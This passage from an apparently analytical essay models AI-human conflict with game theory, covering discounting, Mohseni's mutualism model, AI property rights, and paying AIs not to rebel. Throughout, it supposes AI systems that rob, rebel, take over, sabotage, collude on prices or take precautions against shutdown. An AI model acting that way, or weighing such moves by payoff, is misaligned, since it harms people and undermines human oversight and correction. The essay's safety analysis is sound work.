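McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 people at a Los Angeles university. The prize was 100 points a round, arms cost each player 30, and a fight destroyed 30, so the threshold was 30/90, or one third. Players could split the prize and get 20 points each per round, or either could force a coin flip. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in any later round, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and got nothing after that. The chance of another round was 0, 50 or 75 percent. As predicted, 39 of the 72 players chose the flip more often at both 50 and 75 percent than at 0, and only five never chose it.

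The experiment varied the chance that the game would continue, so it tested the players' response to a hazard rate rather than their patience. The sides were also equally strong. But people and a powerful AI that distrusted each other might face similar ongoing burdens, such as monitoring on one side and precautions against shutdown on the other. A patient AI would gain more than an impatient one from ending those burdens by force, and patient people would have more reason to shut the AI down permanently.

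The result holds only if the two sides cannot make an enforceable agreement to disarm. McBride and Skaperdas expect people who value the future to have more reason to build courts and other institutions that can enforce such agreements. Patience could therefore make conflict more likely where these institutions are missing, but also make people more willing to fund them.

Patience can delay an agreement even when both sides want one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models two states that have to choose between two deals, each favouring one of them. They hold out until one gives in, and then both have to keep to the deal. A low discount rate makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also makes it worthwhile to hold out longer for a better one.

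Suppose cooperation would produce benefits of 1 a year, the possible splits are 60–40 and 40–60, and each side loses 0.1 a year while they argue. If neither gives in at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of 0.2/ρ years, where ρ is the discount rate. That is four years at 5 percent and about five months at 50 percent. The players in Rubinstein's model avoid this delay partly because they can propose any split.

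Fearon also finds that a state with more to lose without a deal will accept more lopsided terms. So how much each side needs the other can matter as much as how long it is willing to wait.

### Patient sellers and their customers

Patience may also harm a weaker party by helping stronger ones cooperate against it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation. The result held when the number of sellers or their costs changed.

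In theory, this kind of punishment deters only a seller that cares about later profits. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section, for example, two sellers can sustain high prices only if their discount factors are at least 0.5, so customers would be better off if the sellers were impatient.

A low discount factor in training may still be unreliable protection. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning agents sometimes learned to cooperate with their own past moves at a discount factor of 0, although in theory they should not.

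Economists also disagree about which pricing programs really collude. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) analysed asynchronous programs, which learn only from the prices they charge. Calvano and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored new prices mechanically, and that asynchronous programs do learn genuine collusion when they explore at random. All these programs are far simpler than a language model, so they are better evidence that patience can harm customers than of how an advanced AI would set prices.

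### When the strong side no longer needs the weak one

In the workshop example, the AI got g per period from trade, S from a robbery, and d per period afterwards. Suppose it builds its own machines and makes the parts just as cheaply, so that d equals g. With g = 1 and S = 10, trading for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) and robbing the workshop is worth 10 + δ/(1 − δ). Robbery is therefore worth 9 more at any discount factor below 1. If d is greater than g, the AI gains even more from robbery. In either case, no discount factor below 1 will sustain the exchange.

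The change is gradual. When d is 0.99, the AI gives up 9 by not robbing the workshop and gains only 0.01 per period, so it will hold back only if its discount rate is below about 0.1 percent per period. Patience can make the AI put more weight on what it would lose by robbing the workshop, but only if it still depends on the workshop for something.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) extends this reasoning to the relationship between humanity and AI. Mohseni uses a model to examine whether people would be better off than they were before AI, not just better off than if they refused to deal with it. The two sides divide one unit of resources. The AI produces an amount proportional to the share it keeps if people help it, and only a fraction θ of that amount if they don't, so θ measures its independence from people.

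An AI that cares nothing for people can benefit from a bargain that also leaves people better off only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Here x̄ is the share that keeps human labour and institutions running, and x_h is the share that makes people as well off as they were before AI. The right side falls as people need more, and the left side rises as the AI depends on them less. In Mohseni's worked version, x_h is 20 percent if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. The AI would then be better off giving people what they need only if it would lose more than 20 percent of its output without them.

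The AI's overall capability doesn't appear in this condition, because it raises output with and without people in the same proportion. Bargaining power doesn't appear either. Mohseni represents it by a number p between 0 and 1 that covers patience, speed and the ability to make commitments. The AI's patience can therefore affect only how the two sides divide the gains from a mutually beneficial bargain, not whether one exists.

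As p approaches 1, people end up with the larger of what they would have if bargaining failed and the minimum that keeps them working. The minimum applies only if the AI still prefers paying it to producing alone. Suppose x̄ is 10 percent in the example above, and people would lose half of what they had before AI if bargaining failed. With x_h at 20 percent, they would end up with about 62 percent of their previous welfare, even if the AI depended on them completely. In this case, a patient AI leaves people worse off than before because they could lose things they already had if bargaining failed.

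#### How much the AI would have to care

People might also protect themselves by threatening to damage the AI's output if bargaining fails. Let c be the fraction of output they could destroy. They can then keep their old standard of living without the AI's goodwill only if x_h is less than 1 − θ + c. For a fully independent AI in the example, people would need the ability to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni expects this to get harder as the AI becomes more capable, since the same damage would be a smaller fraction of its output.

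Without dependence or a credible threat, people rely on the AI caring about them. The weight it has to give their welfare, in the limit of full bargaining power, is

κ/(κ + u′),

where κ is what the AI could produce from an extra unit of resources and u′ is what that unit is worth to people at their old standard of living. In the same example, the required weight rises from about 0.84 when κ is 10 to 0.998 when κ is 1,000. The particular numbers depend on the units, but the weight approaches 1 in any fixed units if κ grows without limit and u′ does not.

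One caring AI system would not be enough to protect people's share of resources if uncaring systems multiplied faster. Suppose AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and the caring ones leave 20 percent to people. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems, they have to take at least 40 percent of each caught system's resources to keep the uncaring ones from spreading faster than the caring ones. The AI systems' own discount rates don't affect this threshold, although an impatient developer might neglect the monitoring.

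#### Whether the assumptions hold

The claim that AI would need nearly perfect alignment depends on the AI having what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, where its use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. Many open-ended goals benefit from more resources, but developers might be able to train systems whose goals have a ceiling, like the one in Forethought's formula for risk aversion.

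Growth could also weaken the assumption. If resources become more productive for people as fast as they do for the AI, the required weight stops rising. In Mohseni's worked version, it stays at about 0.73 if the two measures are equal. Mohseni accepts this but replies that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that an uncaring AI doesn't gain a reason to meet human needs just because they take few resources.

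It is less certain that AI will become independent of people. Independence would require AI to do essentially all human work and robots to run the whole supply chain for chips and power, and new tasks for people might keep appearing. Mohseni assumes that independence will rise and does not try to forecast when. The assumption seems plausible for a sufficiently advanced system, but the model gives little indication of how long people will have before AI is independent of them.

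Comparative advantage is a weaker reply than it first appears. People may still add something to production even if AI is better at every task, so θ stays below 1, but exchange protects them only if what they add is worth more than the resources they need. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

An AI can also depend on people in general without depending on any particular person. If several identical workshops sell the same part, the AI can make them compete, and each ends up no better off than it would have been without a deal. A group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, keeps its leverage. Everyone else then depends on how that group treats them.

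According to Mohseni, Barnett (2024) argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. This is right if harming them would gain it nothing. In the workshop example, an AI with its own machines has no reason to rob a workshop with an empty bank account and worthless tools. But an AI that wanted land or electricity could harm people just by outbidding them. Once an AI is independent, exchange with people will end, but whether they then suffer depends on what the AI wants and what stops it from taking it.

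### Trade under legal rights

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. An AI that could keep its earnings and sue a customer would have more to gain from trade. It would also have something to lose, since a court could confiscate its property if it stole. According to Mohseni, the proposal aims to make repeated, mutually beneficial trade possible between people and AI.

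These rights would change the workshop calculation. Enforceable contracts would increase g, because the AI could rely on being paid, and the threat of a fine would reduce what it could expect to keep from a robbery. If it had savings of 20 and a court took them immediately after it stole 10, it would be worse off, however impatient it was.

Courts are seldom that quick. To an AI with a half-life of three months, a fine five years away would count for about a millionth of its value, compared with nearly a third for one with a half-life of three years. Legal deterrence therefore works much better on patient systems. To deter impatient ones, people would need to hold a deposit in advance or be able to freeze accounts at once.

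Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni argues that this exception becomes the main case as AI grows more independent, because the gains from trade shrink towards nothing. Law could still protect people, but someone would have to enforce it against a much stronger party. If the enforcer is another AI, people would depend on that AI's goodwill.

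Rights would probably be most useful while AI systems are capable enough to trade but not yet capable enough to do without people or ignore the courts. There is also a commitment problem during this time. People may expect an AI to demand terms that are worse for them once it is stronger, and so stop its development while they still can, even if both sides would gain from continuing. A binding promise about later terms would avoid this if the AI could not escape it after becoming stronger.

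### Paying AIs not to rebel

People could also make cooperation worth more to an AI by paying it. The very risk-averse AI in Forethought's example prefers a 51 percent chance of being paid $394 to a 50 percent chance of owning the universe. The $394 is a present value, so the size of the regular payments needed to match it depends on how fast the AI discounts the future.

A steady payment of w a year is worth w/ρ today, so the payment has to be ρ × $394 a year. This is the workshop condition again, with $394 in place of S. The table gives the daily payment and the single sum people would have to promise if they paid only after ten years.

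| How the AI discounts | Payment per day | Single payment after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5 cents | $650 |
| 10% a year | 11 cents | $1,070 |
| 50% a year | 54 cents | $58,000 |
| Half-life of three months | $2.99 | $433 trillion |

The daily payments are all small compared with the value of a capable system's work. If copies of the AI don't care about each other's pay, people would have to pay every copy, but a few dollars a day each would probably be affordable. Forethought also considers an AI that is much less risk-averse and needs 10,000 times as much. Its impatience could become expensive, because its daily pay would be about $1,100 at a discount rate of 10 percent and about $30,000 with a half-life of three months.

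In this example, moderate impatience raises the price of cooperation without making rebellion much less attractive. A prize of $100 trillion two years away would still be worth about $390 billion today to an AI with a discounting half-life of three months. Forethought's formula gives that sum almost the same value as the full prize, because both are far above the level at which extra wealth stops mattering to the AI. With a half-life of two weeks, the same prize would be worth about two cents.

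#### Immediate and deferred payment

The form of payment should suit the AI's goals. A system that cares only about its present task needs something it can use before the task ends, such as extra computing time. A system with long-term goals could accept money in escrow, since it cares what the money achieves later, even if developers have retired the system by then.

People who defer paying an AI can wait until they have better tools to check whether it secretly sabotaged its work, and they don't give it resources that it could use against them in the meantime. Forethought adds that people may be richer by the time the payment is due. The AI also gains an interest in people staying able to pay, but only if it trusts them to keep the promise.

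People can safely buy from an impatient AI only what they can check quickly. If the AI points out a hidden fault in its own code, they can confirm the fault and pay the AI the same day. A promise not to sabotage anything for five years is much harder to buy, because the AI will have spent its early payments before anyone knows whether it kept its word. Ongoing daily payments help only if people would notice a breach soon enough to stop paying.

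Some people object that such payments reward threats, as ransoms do. Refusing to pay ransoms works because it leaves kidnappers no reason to take hostages. But a misaligned AI might benefit from rebelling even if nobody ever offered to pay it, so refusing to negotiate would not remove its motive. The objection is stronger if an AI could create a new danger whenever it wanted more pay.

Payment can also fail if the AI is too cautious. Forethought notes that an extremely risk-averse system would steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. Such a system would not try to take over the universe, but it could keep stealing small amounts. Designers would therefore need a system that is cautious about large gambles but does not prefer every small, safe theft to honest pay.

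No payment is enough for an AI of this kind if it thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. If it sees a 99 percent chance that rebellion succeeds and a 98 percent chance that people pay, it prefers to rebel however much they offer and however patient it is. Forethought therefore considers deals with earlier, weaker systems more promising, because those systems could reveal their own misalignment or do safety research before anyone builds an AI so sure of winning.
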